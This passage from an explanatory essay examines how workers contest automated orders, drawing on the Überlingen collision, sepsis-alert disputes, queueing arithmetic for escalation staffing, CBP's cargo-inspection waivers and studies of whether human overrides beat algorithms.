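| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
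| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no official role on the flight said the system was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew did not acknowledge the controller's instruction, probably because they were disagreeing about it, so the controller repeated it, and that ended the discussion. He also said the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew followed the system and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

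The copilot had raised a correct challenge within three seconds, but the crew had no clear rule for settling it. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to the system's commands. But it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, and its table of responses listed the command to climb under "Recommendation to the crew". International rules allowed the captain to use his best judgement. BFU found that these incomplete and partly contradictory rules were one of the systemic causes of the accident.

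BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss civil aviation office, says that pilots must now obey an advisory immediately, even if air traffic control has told them something else. Crews have often not done so. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report on a study of radar data from nine million flight hours. The study classified only 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% the crew either did not follow the command or flew the opposite way. Compliance had improved markedly 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

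These numbers are alarming, but radar data can't distinguish a pilot who refused from one who misread the display. EUROCONTROL lists both among the causes, along with pilots obeying the controller instead. Pilots evidently need practice as well as a clear rule. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on the system but had never trained with it in a simulator.

The case for "comply and contest afterwards" is very strong here because the pilot has no time and poor evidence, and disobedience endangers others. An organisation that wants immediate obedience for efficiency can't use the same argument if its orders leave workers ten minutes to think.

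### Minutes: the stop cord and the sepsis alert

Factories have long had a way to handle disputes that take minutes. In Toyota's assembly plants, a worker who notices a fault, or can't finish a job in time, pulls a cord above the line, which lights a lamp and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem.

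The cord is a hold with a short delay. The worker doesn't have to prove anything before pulling it. If nobody comes, the line stops, so managers have a strong reason to send someone quickly. This suits a factory because a stopped line loses only production, while a fault can get buried under other parts and cost much more to repair. A hospital can't stop work in the same way, because its patients may get worse while they wait.

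Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has to be treated early, so many American hospitals use software that looks for signs of it in patients' records. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure at a hospital in Nevada. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told one of them, Adam Hart, to take the patient to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

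Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys weren't working properly, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart had a good reason to object, because he could point to a fact that explained why the usual treatment might harm this patient. The case rests largely on his own account, as the hospital would not comment. Journalists are also less likely to hear from nurses who refused an order that turned out to be right. The alert may have been correct that the patient had sepsis, but Hart disputed the treatment that the protocol called for.

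A doctor was within earshot only by luck. A better procedure would send for one as soon as a nurse objects, and would hold only the disputed part of the order. Hart had no objection to taking the patient to a room or checking her vital signs, so that work could continue while somebody fetched the doctor, and the hold would delay much less of the patient's care.

The challenge should also leave a record that reaches the people who maintain the alert or write the protocol. Scientific American mentions no such record in Hart's case, but the public AI Incident Database lists the case on its *Nurses* page under 17 February 2026, a few years after it happened.

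Some hospitals specify who can change an order. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the software had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report, her hospital required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override. This kind of override depends on the nurse being able to reach a doctor.

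Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts Inpatient Nurse Workflow* (2025), a procedure for an American hospital group's wards, has the nurse notify the doctor or other clinician responsible for the patient when an alert appears, and record the notification. The clinician then decides on care, so every alert gets a human decision before treatment and no nurse has to defy anyone. However, every false alarm takes up the clinician's time too. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts Emergency Nurse Workflow* (2025) lets staff in the group's emergency departments clear alerts as needed. This is quicker, but a tired nurse could clear a true alert along with the false ones.

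Our Lady of the Lake, a hospital in Louisiana, moved the nurse's judgement ahead of the order. Hatfield (2025), in *How a Sepsis Protocol Is Changing Care Delivery for ED Nurses*, describes the change as a new protocol led by emergency department nurses. The software now prompts the nurse to record whether the patient is confused or might have an infection, which she can check at the bedside. *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives*, published by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, says that the protocol eliminates unnecessary tests and that the hospital has cut sepsis deaths by 39%. That is the hospital's own figure, with no comparison group, so other changes may explain some or all of the fall. The design is still sensible, because collecting the nurse's evidence first should prevent some wrong orders from reaching her.

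### Why an escalation needs spare staff

All of these procedures depend on somebody being free to answer. Suppose one supervisor can settle c disputes an hour and a new ones arrive each hour. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time from raising a dispute to getting a ruling:

T = 1/(c − a)

A supervisor who can settle 12 disputes an hour spends an average of five minutes on each. If 6 arrive an hour, the average time from dispute to ruling is 1/(12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes. If 11 arrive an hour, less than twice as many, the average is six times as long, or 60 minutes, of which 55 are spent waiting. At 12 an hour, the queue keeps growing.

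The formula follows from L, the average number of disputes ahead of a new one, including the one the supervisor is handling. Each of these and the new dispute takes 1/c hours, so T = (L + 1)/c. During those T hours, another aT disputes arrive, and in a stable queue that equals L. Substituting aT for L gives T = (aT + 1)/c, so T = 1/(c − a).

Waits also vary widely around the average. If the supervisor takes disputes in order of arrival, the share still without a ruling after t hours is e^(−(c − a)t). With a 15-minute deadline, 22% of disputes miss it at 6 arrivals an hour, and 78% at 11. At the higher rate, the usual outcome is therefore whatever the written procedure prescribes for a dispute nobody answers.

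The delay can also change which interim rule is best. In the earlier calculation, a hold took 15 minutes, which is right when rulings take ten. If rulings take an hour, a hold takes 65 minutes, longer than the inspection itself. Even an officer who is certain the order is wrong would then do better to open the container.

At 11 disputes an hour, adding a second supervisor to the same queue would cut the average time to an answer from 60 minutes to about 6. Each supervisor would have no dispute to settle slightly more than half the time. This spare time makes quick answers possible, though it looks wasteful on a staffing report.

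The formula assumes that disputes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody gives up, and that the supervisor does nothing else. It also assumes that the lengths of disputes follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are long. If every dispute took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 disputes an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. The result is also a long-run average, so a shift that starts with no queue may end before the delays have fully built up.

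Real offices can also differ from these assumptions in the other direction. A faulty update may cause thirty officers to object within ten minutes, and supervisors have meetings and other duties. Workers also give up, so a queue may be short because rulings are fast or because workers have stopped asking for them.

The Überlingen collision shows the danger of staffing for average demand. Two controllers were on duty in Zurich's control room that night, but one had gone to rest, as management had allowed for years when traffic was light. The other was covering two workstations. He had few aircraft to handle, but they needed him at the same time, because a delayed flight needed guidance to a nearby airport while two others were on course to collide. The main telephone system and the visual conflict warning were off for maintenance, and the backup telephone system did not work. According to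 the BFU, the visual warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not notice the conflict in time.

Alerts can overload front-line workers in the same way. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he estimated about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess each one in person, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. His employer says it tests its systems rigorously. Fewer false alerts would give nurses more time for high-risk patients and leave fewer disputes to settle.

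### Days: formal review

A review that takes days can find out why an order was wrong and change the rule that produced it, but it comes too late to save an officer from spending an hour on a pointless inspection. It can also decide an individual case when waiting does little harm and the ordered action is drastic, such as an automated order to suspend a warehouse's customs licence.

Aviation again has a useful model. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines have procedures for pilots to report TCAS events and problems with the system, for analysing the reports, and for giving feedback. It also recommends that airlines regularly monitor advisories using recorded flight data, so a review doesn't depend on a pilot's memory or willingness to complain.

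The reviewers also count an advisory as a nuisance, or false alarm, unless the aircraft would at some moment have been less than 750 feet apart vertically and less than 2 nautical miles apart horizontally (1.2 at lower altitudes) without the system. Analysts can apply this test afterwards, which pilots can't do in the cockpit.

Customs would need its own standard. A review should consider whether the order relied on wrong data, or whether the officer had evidence beforehand that should have led the administration to cancel it. Finding nothing in the container wouldn't be enough to show that the order was wrong, since even sensible orders often lead to clean containers. The person who wrote the risk profile should contribute to the review but shouldn't be the only judge, since people tend to defend their own work.

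### What research on contestability offers workers

Researchers have written a lot about how to make automated decisions open to challenge, mostly to help the people affected by them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the main proposals. Lyons and colleagues argued in 2021 that an organisation has to decide what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review a challenge gets. The procedure then consists of the decision, notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and the review, in that order.

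Alfrink and colleagues (2022) looked at the whole life of a system, from the business case to monitoring after launch. They recommended technical features such as built-in safeguards, explanations, and ways for people to control a decision or ask a human to intervene. They also recommended organisational practices, including quality checks before and after launch and outside oversight.

The evidence behind these frameworks is thin. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out that Lyons and colleagues based their framework on responses to an Australian ethics framework, and Alfrink and colleagues based theirs on a literature review, so neither tested what people need. Alfrink co-wrote the 2025 study, which makes the criticism easier to accept.

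Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each to imagine that a risk model designed for Amsterdam had flagged their property as an illegal holiday let. The interviewees wanted to know who was responsible, talk to the officials, and get help understanding the decision. They also wanted support in making their case, including from others in the same position. Amsterdam had not put the model into use, so these are people's expectations of a challenge rather than experiences of one.

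Few of these studies concern the workers who carry out decisions. Yurrita and colleagues mention earlier research on the views of staff who work with such systems, but its purpose was to identify obstacles to making the systems contestable.

Much of Lyons and colleagues' list applies to workers with little change. An officer needs to know which orders she may contest and who will answer, whether or not the law gives her a right to a review. She also needs a short explanation that includes something she can check on the spot. Workers probably share the wish to talk to somebody. Hart's dispute ended with a conversation, and Belgian customs experts learned about officers' problems by meeting with them.

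Other parts fit workers less well. Being told matters a great deal to a citizen, who may otherwise never learn that software had a role in a decision, but a worker sees the order herself. Researchers also discuss "recourse", which means changing the facts a model uses in order to get a different result. It is fine for a citizen to pay off a debt to improve a credit score, but a hotline worker who adjusts her entries until she gets the score she wants is corrupting the data. She should still be able to correct a genuine mistake.

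Deciding who should bear the burden of proof is more difficult. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that a system's operator should have to show that the system's decision was fair, because the person affected has little information and a lot to lose. A customs officer often has better information about the goods than the operator does, and usually loses only time. She might also have taken a bribe, so it seems reasonable to expect a specific, recorded reason from her, but not proof that the order was wrong, which she could often get only by carrying it out. Hart was speaking for a patient who stood to lose a great deal, so a hospital should accept weaker grounds for holding a dangerous treatment than customs does for skipping a search.

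The biggest gap in Lyons and colleagues' sequence is that it has no interim rule for what to do while a challenge is pending, perhaps because a citizen usually contests a decision that somebody has already made. For a worker, what to do in the meantime may be the only decision that matters. Kaminski and Urban (2021), also summarised in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, distinguish between laws that spell out the notice, deadlines and form of a challenge in advance and laws that grant a right to contest but leave the details for later. Workers with only seconds or minutes to act need the details in advance, as with the phrase "Unable, TCAS RA", which works because nobody has to interpret it.

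Workers also have an advantage that the frameworks give little weight to. A citizen typically contests one decision, but an officer may receive hundreds of orders from the same profile. After the tenth load of factory seconds, she can challenge the price rule itself, and a ruling in her favour would spare her colleagues the same problem with later loads.

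## How customs officers set aside an automated order to inspect

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has written rules on who may set aside an automated order to inspect sea cargo, on what grounds and with whose approval. *Supply Chain Security* (2015), an audit by GAO, the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains the procedure and examines how officers used it. The audit covers fiscal years 2009 to 2013, and CBP has since changed some of the rules.

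### From an automatic hold to a waiver

Carriers generally had to send CBP a list of a ship's cargo 24 hours before loading it at the foreign port. Importers had to supply ten more details, such as the country of origin. This information went into the Automated Targeting System, software that CBP introduced in 1999. One set of its rules assigned points for signs of terrorism, which the system added up as in the formula given earlier. It then classed each shipment as low, medium or high risk and put every high-risk one on hold.

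The hold was an automated order to examine the shipment. An official whom CBP calls a targeter looked into it from an office at or near a port. She could use government databases, public records, internet searches and what she knew about the port.

If she found no reason to lift the hold, an enforcement team scanned the shipment with X-rays or gamma rays and checked it for radiation. When the image showed something odd, CBP had the container unpacked. Otherwise the team released it.

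The targeter could release a shipment without examination if CBP policy listed its category as a standard exception. She recorded the exception in CBP's cargo database, and the shipment left the port. CBP keeps the list of exceptions secret, so outsiders can't judge how broad it was.

If no exception applied but the officer's research convinced her that there was no security risk, she could ask for a waiver for an "articulable reason", meaning one she could put into words for that particular shipment. The waiver needed approval from the port director or someone the director had appointed.

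In GAO's example, a shipper's name matches an entry on a terrorist watch list, but the targeter does more research and finds that the shipper isn't the person on the list. Suppose the threshold is 100 points, the match adds 80, and other rules add 35. The shipment scores 115 and goes on hold. Without the false match it would have scored 35, and nobody would have looked at it. The targeter's finding removes the cause of the order, so it is a stronger reason to set the order aside than the chipped floor tiles in the earlier example, which only made an irregularity less likely.

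It wouldn't always be enough, though. If the other rules had added 105 points, the shipment would still belong on hold even though the targeter was right about the match. So she needs to know which rules fired and how many points each one added.

### Why the power to waive sat at a desk

The front-line workers on the enforcement team received the order to inspect after somebody else had decided to keep it. Like the Belgian officers who inspect what a control room schedules, they couldn't cancel the examination, but they could make it longer or shorter by judging whether a scan looked suspicious. GAO describes no way for a team member to take an objection back to the targeter.

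One advantage of leaving the decision to the targeter is that it can be made early. According to CBP's data, targeters reviewed 99% of high-risk shipments before they were loaded onto a ship. A hold causes very little disruption while the container is still abroad, but a dispute on the quay delays the cargo and occupies the team.

The disadvantage is that the targeter decides from records, some of which arrive late. Importers could file the documents for calculating duty several days after the cargo arrived, and the system then scored the shipment again. The new documents might lower the score below the threshold by confirming that a company belonged to CBP's trusted-trader programme. They might also raise the score above the threshold after the shipment had left the port.

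Denying the examiners a waiver probably did little harm in most cases, because the minimum examination was a scan. If a scan takes ten minutes and would catch everything, a waiver makes sense only when the chance of an irregularity is below 10/1,200, or about 0.8%, rather than the earlier 5%. Few examiners could be that sure that a closed container had no irregularities, and running the scan is usually quicker than arguing about it. The case for letting them object is stronger once the team has to unpack the goods.

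The rules also made it easier to add an examination than to remove one. Targeters could put low-risk and medium-risk shipments on hold at their own discretion. Policy did not require anyone to approve a standard exception, which a smuggler could have exploited by bribing a targeter. But all four targeting units that GAO visited reviewed exceptions in the same way as other waivers, which gives some protection against bribery and adds to supervisors' work.

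### What the auditors found

About 11.6 million shipments a year reached the United States by sea, and the system rated fewer than 1% of them as high risk. CBP examined the vast majority of these high-risk shipments. On average, fewer than 10% of them had a waiver or no recorded outcome. The public version of the audit omits the exact numbers for security reasons.

Officers rarely set these orders aside, much less often than the Allegheny hotline staff, who waived about a third of their mandatory investigations. A low rate is desirable when a mistake could let in a weapon and an examination is fairly cheap. GAO examined the definitions and the records, but nobody went back to open the shipments that targeters had released, so it is unclear whether the waivers were right.

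GAO chose its four units because they appeared to waive the largest share of high-risk shipments. Officials there defined some standard exceptions differently. CBP's policy listed the exceptions without defining them, so each unit had developed its own criteria from experience. GAO concluded that some units might be holding shipments they should waive and others waiving shipments they should examine. A smuggler who learned of the differences could have chosen the most lenient port.

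When targeters waived inspections for articulable reasons, the units followed the approval procedure but kept poor records. A 2007 memorandum required targeters to choose a specific menu option in the database for every such waiver and to explain the waiver in the comments. Some targeters didn't know about the memorandum and chose other options, so CBP could not separate waivers based on a targeter's judgement from those that followed the standard list. Under CBP policy, officers were supposed to use judgement-based waivers "judiciously", but the agency had no good way to check whether they did.

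GAO then reviewed 80 shipments with officials at the units. CBP's data listed 40 as waived and 40 as neither examined nor waived.

| What had actually happened | Listed as waived | Listed as neither |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 28 | 2 |
| Examined or waived, but the record was wrong, missing or not linked | 3 | 12 |
| Neither examined nor waived | 2 | – |
| Score not high when the shipment arrived | 5 | 16 |
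| Carrier had cancelled the shipment | 2 | 10 |

Only 28 of the 40 listed waivers were real. On the second list, only two shipments had needed an examination or a waiver and received neither, although the list seems to show 40 dangerous shipments that CBP let go. Most of the others had never been high-risk arrivals, and in 12 cases officers had done their job but the data didn't show it.

These proportions don't apply to CBP as a whole because GAO did not draw the shipments at random. It picked the first 40 to cover a variety of waiver reasons, and deliberately included cancelled shipments and late scores in the second 40. Those two problems made up an average of 8% of the shipments listed as waived across all the data from 2009 to 2013, compared with seven of the 40 in the sample (18%). Because of errors in the data, the four units also may not have had the highest waiver rates. The sample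 is good evidence that the records contained several kinds of error, but weak evidence of how common each kind was.

### Why CBP's own checks missed the errors

CBP already had a self-inspection system, in which port directors checked a sample of shipments and answered three questions about whether staff had held, examined and recorded them properly. None of the questions covered whether a waiver was justified. The reported compliance rate was over 93% in both the 2011 and 2012 rounds, so CBP switched from annual checks to checks every two years.

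Each port sampled 10 to 20 shipments per question, regardless of its size. The ports served by the units GAO visited handled from about 146,000 to 4.4 million shipments a year. If the largest of these ports made mistakes on 10% of its high-risk shipments and the smallest made none, equal samples would suggest a combined error rate of 5%. If high-risk shipments were equally common at both, the true combined rate would be 9.7%, because the large port handled almost all the shipments.

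CBP also calculated the rate by worksheet instead of by shipment. A worksheet failed whether it contained one mistake or every shipment on it was wrong, so headquarters couldn't distinguish a port where somebody had made a single mistake from a port where nobody followed the policy.

### Houston's missing menu option

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, looked more closely at the Houston seaport. Homeland Security Today's *CBP's Houston Seaport Needs Improved Documentation of High-Risk Shipment Waivers* reports that the port handled 7,192 high-risk shipments in fiscal 2013. Officers left nearly 60% of them unexamined because a standard exception applied or the port director had waived the examination.

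That is a striking figure beside a national average of under 10%. GAO's numbers imply fewer than 116,000 high-risk shipments in an average year, of which fewer than 11,600 went without an examination. Houston alone would account for about 4,300 of those. If the two audits counted in the same way and 2013 was a typical year, a port with perhaps 6% of the country's high-risk shipments had more than a third of the unexamined ones. (Both shares would be higher if the national totals were well below those limits.)

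Houston's officers may have been too lenient, or the port may have handled unusual cargo. Houston has the largest petrochemical complex in the country, and GAO noted that the mix of shipments could affect how often a unit waived inspections. The inspector general's sample gives some support to the cargo explanation, because half of its 88 standard exceptions belonged to a single category.

The database menu didn't include that category, so an officer who applied it correctly had to select a reason that didn't fit. Training officers wouldn't have solved this. Anyone who later studied the records, or used them to retrain a model, would have found 44 plausible but wrong reasons.

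Records were worse for the waivers that needed the port director's approval. Of the 53 in the sample, 21 (40%) had no usable reason in the menu field. Officers had selected an unsuitable reason for 19 and none for the other two. All but one of the 53 records omitted the name of the person who had approved the waiver. A missing name matters more than a wrong menu option, because a corrupt or careless approval can then go untraced. The inspector general also asked for tighter control over who could approve waivers in the database.

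The inspector general criticised the documentation but concluded that Houston had generally complied with the policy. The audit does not show that officers released anything dangerous.

### What CBP changed, and what remains unclear

A later web summary of GAO's *Supply Chain Security* lists the changes CBP made. In August 2015, CBP told its targeting units that a supervisor must review and approve every articulable-reason waiver in the database. If the software enforces this, it should prevent missing names. A new policy in December 2015 set criteria for the standard exceptions, identified some types of shipment that could never qualify, and required whoever approved an articulable-reason waiver to enter a justification.

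CBP increased the samples for self-inspection and added a question about waived shipments. From May 2016 the database could also produce a report for each port showing how many high-risk shipments had arrived, how many had a waiver, and how many had no recorded outcome. Port directors or their deputies had to review this report and correct any problems.

These sensible changes make it easier for managers to get the monthly totals that matter to them, but a count of waivers can't show whether the reasons given for them were true. GAO accepted the changes based on CBP's new documents and software, and does not report visiting the targeting units again. It would be useful to know whether officials at different ports now define an exception the same way.

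GAO's account of the changes ends in 2016, so it does not show what rules targeters follow in 2026 or how much CBP now uses AI to score sea cargo. The system GAO audited calculated scores by adding up weighted rules. If a machine-learning model produced the score instead, the watch-list objection would be harder to test. The model might combine the match with dozens of other details, so the targeter could not just subtract 80 points. The targeter would need to correct the data and run the model again to see whether the shipment would still be held.

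### The European rule: comply or explain

The European Union has adopted a different arrangement for central orders. Eunews (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to a new customs code on 16 September 2026. The code creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille and a shared database, the EU Customs Data Hub, which will replace at least 111 existing systems.

Under the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that Parliament approved, the new authority will analyse risks for the whole Union and send "control recommendations" to national customs administrations. According to the law's introduction, national administrations should follow these recommendations or give "compelling reasons" for not doing so, a principle it calls "comply or explain". Article 58 requires a national administration to explain itself to the authority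 whenever it does not follow a recommendation.

The text places the duty to give reasons on the national administration, not on the individual officer, and it gives her no right to refuse an inspection. Her administration can turn a recommendation from Lille into an order on her schedule. If she finds floor tiles marked as factory seconds, she still depends on national rules to get the inspection cancelled.

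For the administration itself, the instruction is something between an order and a recommendation. The administration needs a reason to depart from the instruction, but the same article leaves control decisions with national authorities and doesn't require Lille's consent. A US targeter with an articulable reason had to get approval before releasing the shipment, whereas a European administration will be able to decide first and explain afterwards. That is quicker, but a bad decision may be discovered only after the goods have gone.

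National administrations can also still carry out any other controls they consider necessary. Under the new code, as under the old one, customs must choose its controls "primarily" by risk analysis. The new code allows the Data Hub to use AI for this analysis. Under the code, an authority's acts remain its own even if it has automated them, so an administration can't blame the software for a wrong inspection.

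The European Commission still has to adopt rules on how "comply or explain" will work, and these could require anything from a tick in a box to a full account. The difference matters because many explanations will probably be about staffing. The code anticipates this: when a customs office lacks the resources to follow the recommendations, the EU authority must take measures to manage the number of recommendations. That is better than collecting many explanations that cite a lack of staff.

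Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform* (2026) says the code entered into force on 20 September 2026 and generally applies from 21 September 2027, although some provisions have other dates. The duty to explain will probably start then, if the Commission's rules are ready. The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reports that the new authority should begin work in 2027. The Commission may do the authority's risk analysis until the end of June 2028.

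The code also requires customs to record recommendations, decisions and inspection results, including those from random checks, in the Data Hub. Analysts could then compare the recommendations from Lille with what officers found, which was very difficult with the American records. The Hub opens for e-commerce in July 2028 but becomes compulsory for all traders only in March 2034, so a complete record is years away.

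The Commission could still avoid Houston's mistake when it writes its rules. It should test the list of permitted reasons on real cases before launch and include a free-text option for reasons nobody foresaw. It should also ask administrations to pass on the reason given by the officer who saw the goods, so that an official at headquarters doesn't have to explain a decision about a container she has never seen.

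## Whether workers' overrides improve results

GAO could not establish whether the American targeters' waivers were right, because nobody opened the shipments after they were released. Any organisation that allows overrides will lack the same evidence unless it plans in advance to collect it.

A few studies have examined whether workers' overrides improve results, and their findings conflict. Restaurant inspectors in an American city didn't use automated lists that were better than their own, while tax inspectors in Senegal found more evasion than a formula did.

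### What to compare an override with

In the hypothetical customs office, officers who looked before they searched would waive 252 of 630 orders. They would find 133 irregular consignments in the remaining 378 and miss seven among those they waived. Their success rate would rise from 22% to 35%, but that wouldn't prove the waivers helped, because the system could also raise its success rate by issuing fewer orders.

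A fair test compares the worker's final choices with the system's choices at the same number of inspections. The system would drop 252 orders by raising its threshold until only the 378 highest-scoring consignments remain. If the 252 lowest-scoring orders included 25 irregular consignments, inspections under the higher threshold would find 115, which is 18 fewer than the officers found. If they included only three, inspections would find 137, which is more than the officers found, and the office would do better to raise the threshold and skip the five-minute checks.

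The same test works when workers add inspections of their own. Cases that both the worker and the system would inspect cancel out, which leaves

gain from overrides = finds in cases only the worker chose − finds in cases only the system chose

An office can count each find as one, or weight it by the tax recovered or the danger removed.

An inspection added by an officer should be compared with the lowest-scoring orders, which it would replace, rather than with the average order. In Laporte's data from Dakar, with a threshold of 0.02, 10% of all ordered inspections turn up an infraction, but only 6.6% of those scoring between 0.02 and 0.1 do. An officer who finds infractions in 8% of her own picks would therefore improve results by replacing those low-scoring orders, even though her rate is below the system's average.

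### The containers nobody opened

The office knows what its officers found in the containers they opened, but not what was in the ones they waived. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for this problem, where outcomes are known only for the cases people inspect. We can count the seven missed consignments in the example only because the example is invented.

Comparing the total with an earlier period won't reveal them, because a drop of seven could be due to chance. Even if officers inspected everything on the list, the number of finds would typically vary by about ten either side of 140.

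The direct solution is to open a random sample of the waived containers. If seven of the 252 are irregular, a sample of 50 would probably include one or two, with a 21% chance of none. If the officers had been waiving orders at random, about 56 of the 252 would be irregular, and the sample would include about 11. The office could therefore use 50 inspections to distinguish good judgement from guesswork, but not a 3% miss rate from a 6% one. The inspections would also take 50 hours, most of the 60 that the waivers saved. It would make more sense to check a small share of waivers continuously and combine the results over time.

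If an office assigns orders to officers at random, it can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose one officer inspects 95 of every 100 orders and finds 22 irregular consignments, while another inspects 60 and finds 21. The strict officer's 35 extra inspections found one more irregular consignment, so about 3% of the additional consignments the lenient officer waived were irregular. This comparison works only if both officers are equally good at finding irregularities.

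*Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes a large trial of random customs inspections, registered in January 2026. Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue was considering whether to buy new risk software. The existing system clears green-lane declarations without any check, so no one can tell from its records what it misses there. The researchers planned to force about 8,400 declarations into the red lane for inspection.

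According to the analysis plan by Best, Hayat and Dobermann (2026), the trial makes the comparison fair by drawing declarations at random from the green and yellow lanes and hiding the original lane from the officer. She therefore has no reason to treat a formerly green consignment as harmless. A declaration counts as high-risk if her assessment raises the tax by more than 2% and by more than 100,000 rupees. The researchers can then compare how many high-risk declarations each system would have caught and how many harmless ones it would have held up.

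The researchers sample a different share of declarations from each lane, so they weight each sampled declaration by one divided by its chance of selection. If they took one in ten yellow declarations and one in fifty green ones, each yellow result would stand for ten declarations and each green result for fifty. Without the weights, the riskier lane would look larger than it is.

The sample must be large because misses are rare. In the hypothetical office, a random sample of 500 declarations that the system lets through would contain about three irregular ones.

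The second part of the trial involves 96 officers. Half of them can see the new software's warnings about a consignment's value, tariff code and origin, and the other half work as before. The trial tests the software's accuracy using only declarations that went to officers without it, because its warnings could otherwise influence the findings used in the test.

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 4 February, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. IGC's *Introducing anonymity and third-party information to combat customs tax evasion in Pakistan*, the project page of the research centre involved, gives none either. The results should show which software ranks declarations better and whether its warnings help officers find more, but not whether officers choose consignments better than software, because officers don't choose them in this trial.

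### Restaurant inspectors who passed over the better lists

In February and March 2016, the inspections department of a large American city tested two ways of helping its inspectors choose which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment at least twice a year but had time for only 40% of them. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the pilot. The detailed numbers here come from a preliminary draft with the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

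Each inspector first ranked the restaurants she intended to visit. The city's data team then added equal numbers of restaurants chosen by two algorithms. One ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. The other, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), also used ratings, reviews and other details from the website Yelp. The team shuffled all the restaurants into one list and asked the inspector to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

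Shuffling the list of restaurants is another solution to selective labels. If an inspector works from the top and runs out of time after ten visits, those ten are a random sample of the list, so her findings are a fair guide to the restaurants she didn't reach.

However, the inspectors didn't keep to the order. They visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20. A minor violation counts as one point, a critical violation as two, and a violation that directly risks food poisoning as five.

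| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The restaurants the algorithms picked averaged about five more violation points than those inspectors picked, equivalent to one extra violation of the most serious kind. Glaeser and colleagues describe the gain as more than 50%. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own.

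Selective labels are a problem here too, because the inspectors chose which restaurants to visit. They visited about 57 of the 205 that only an algorithm had picked, and may have gone only to those where they already suspected something. For all 205 to be no worse on average than the inspectors' own picks, the other 148 would have to average less than about 4.9 points, well under half the average for the 57 visited. That seems unlikely but not impossible. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' lists, but this check can't detect whether an inspector picked the ones she knew to be dirty.

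The inspectors might also have had other good reasons for their choices. When the city asked them afterwards, they most often cited distance, but a restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they visited next. Their own picks had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 and 153 for the algorithms' picks, a difference too small to rule out chance. They also did not find more serious violations or choose more popular restaurants. In the published article, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors departed from the lists partly to serve other goals, but conclude that they did not serve those goals substantially better overall.

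The inspectors may have been following rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older and cheaper places. The restaurants they prioritised were 7.3 years old on average, while those the algorithms picked averaged 1.7 and 3.2 years. The other differences were small, so this explanation is plausible but far from certain.

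The comparison may be a little unfair to the inspectors. The department asked them to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, which isn't quite the same as ranking them by likely violations. Past violations can also depend as much on how strict the inspector was as on how dirty the kitchen was. The pilot lasted only eight weeks, so inspectors had little time to learn that the new restaurants were worth visiting.

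The simple average of past violations did about as well as the random forest, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. An inspector can challenge the average more easily, because she can understand it and see when it is out of date. She would have much more trouble finding the weak point in a random forest.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed officials at 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority over their choices. One manager quoted in the draft explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, when they get busy and fall behind on hygiene. An algorithm trained on past averages could miss this pattern. But the pattern is a reason to override the list for a few restaurants in spring, and it wouldn't justify overriding most of the list in February.

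### Tax inspectors who beat a formula

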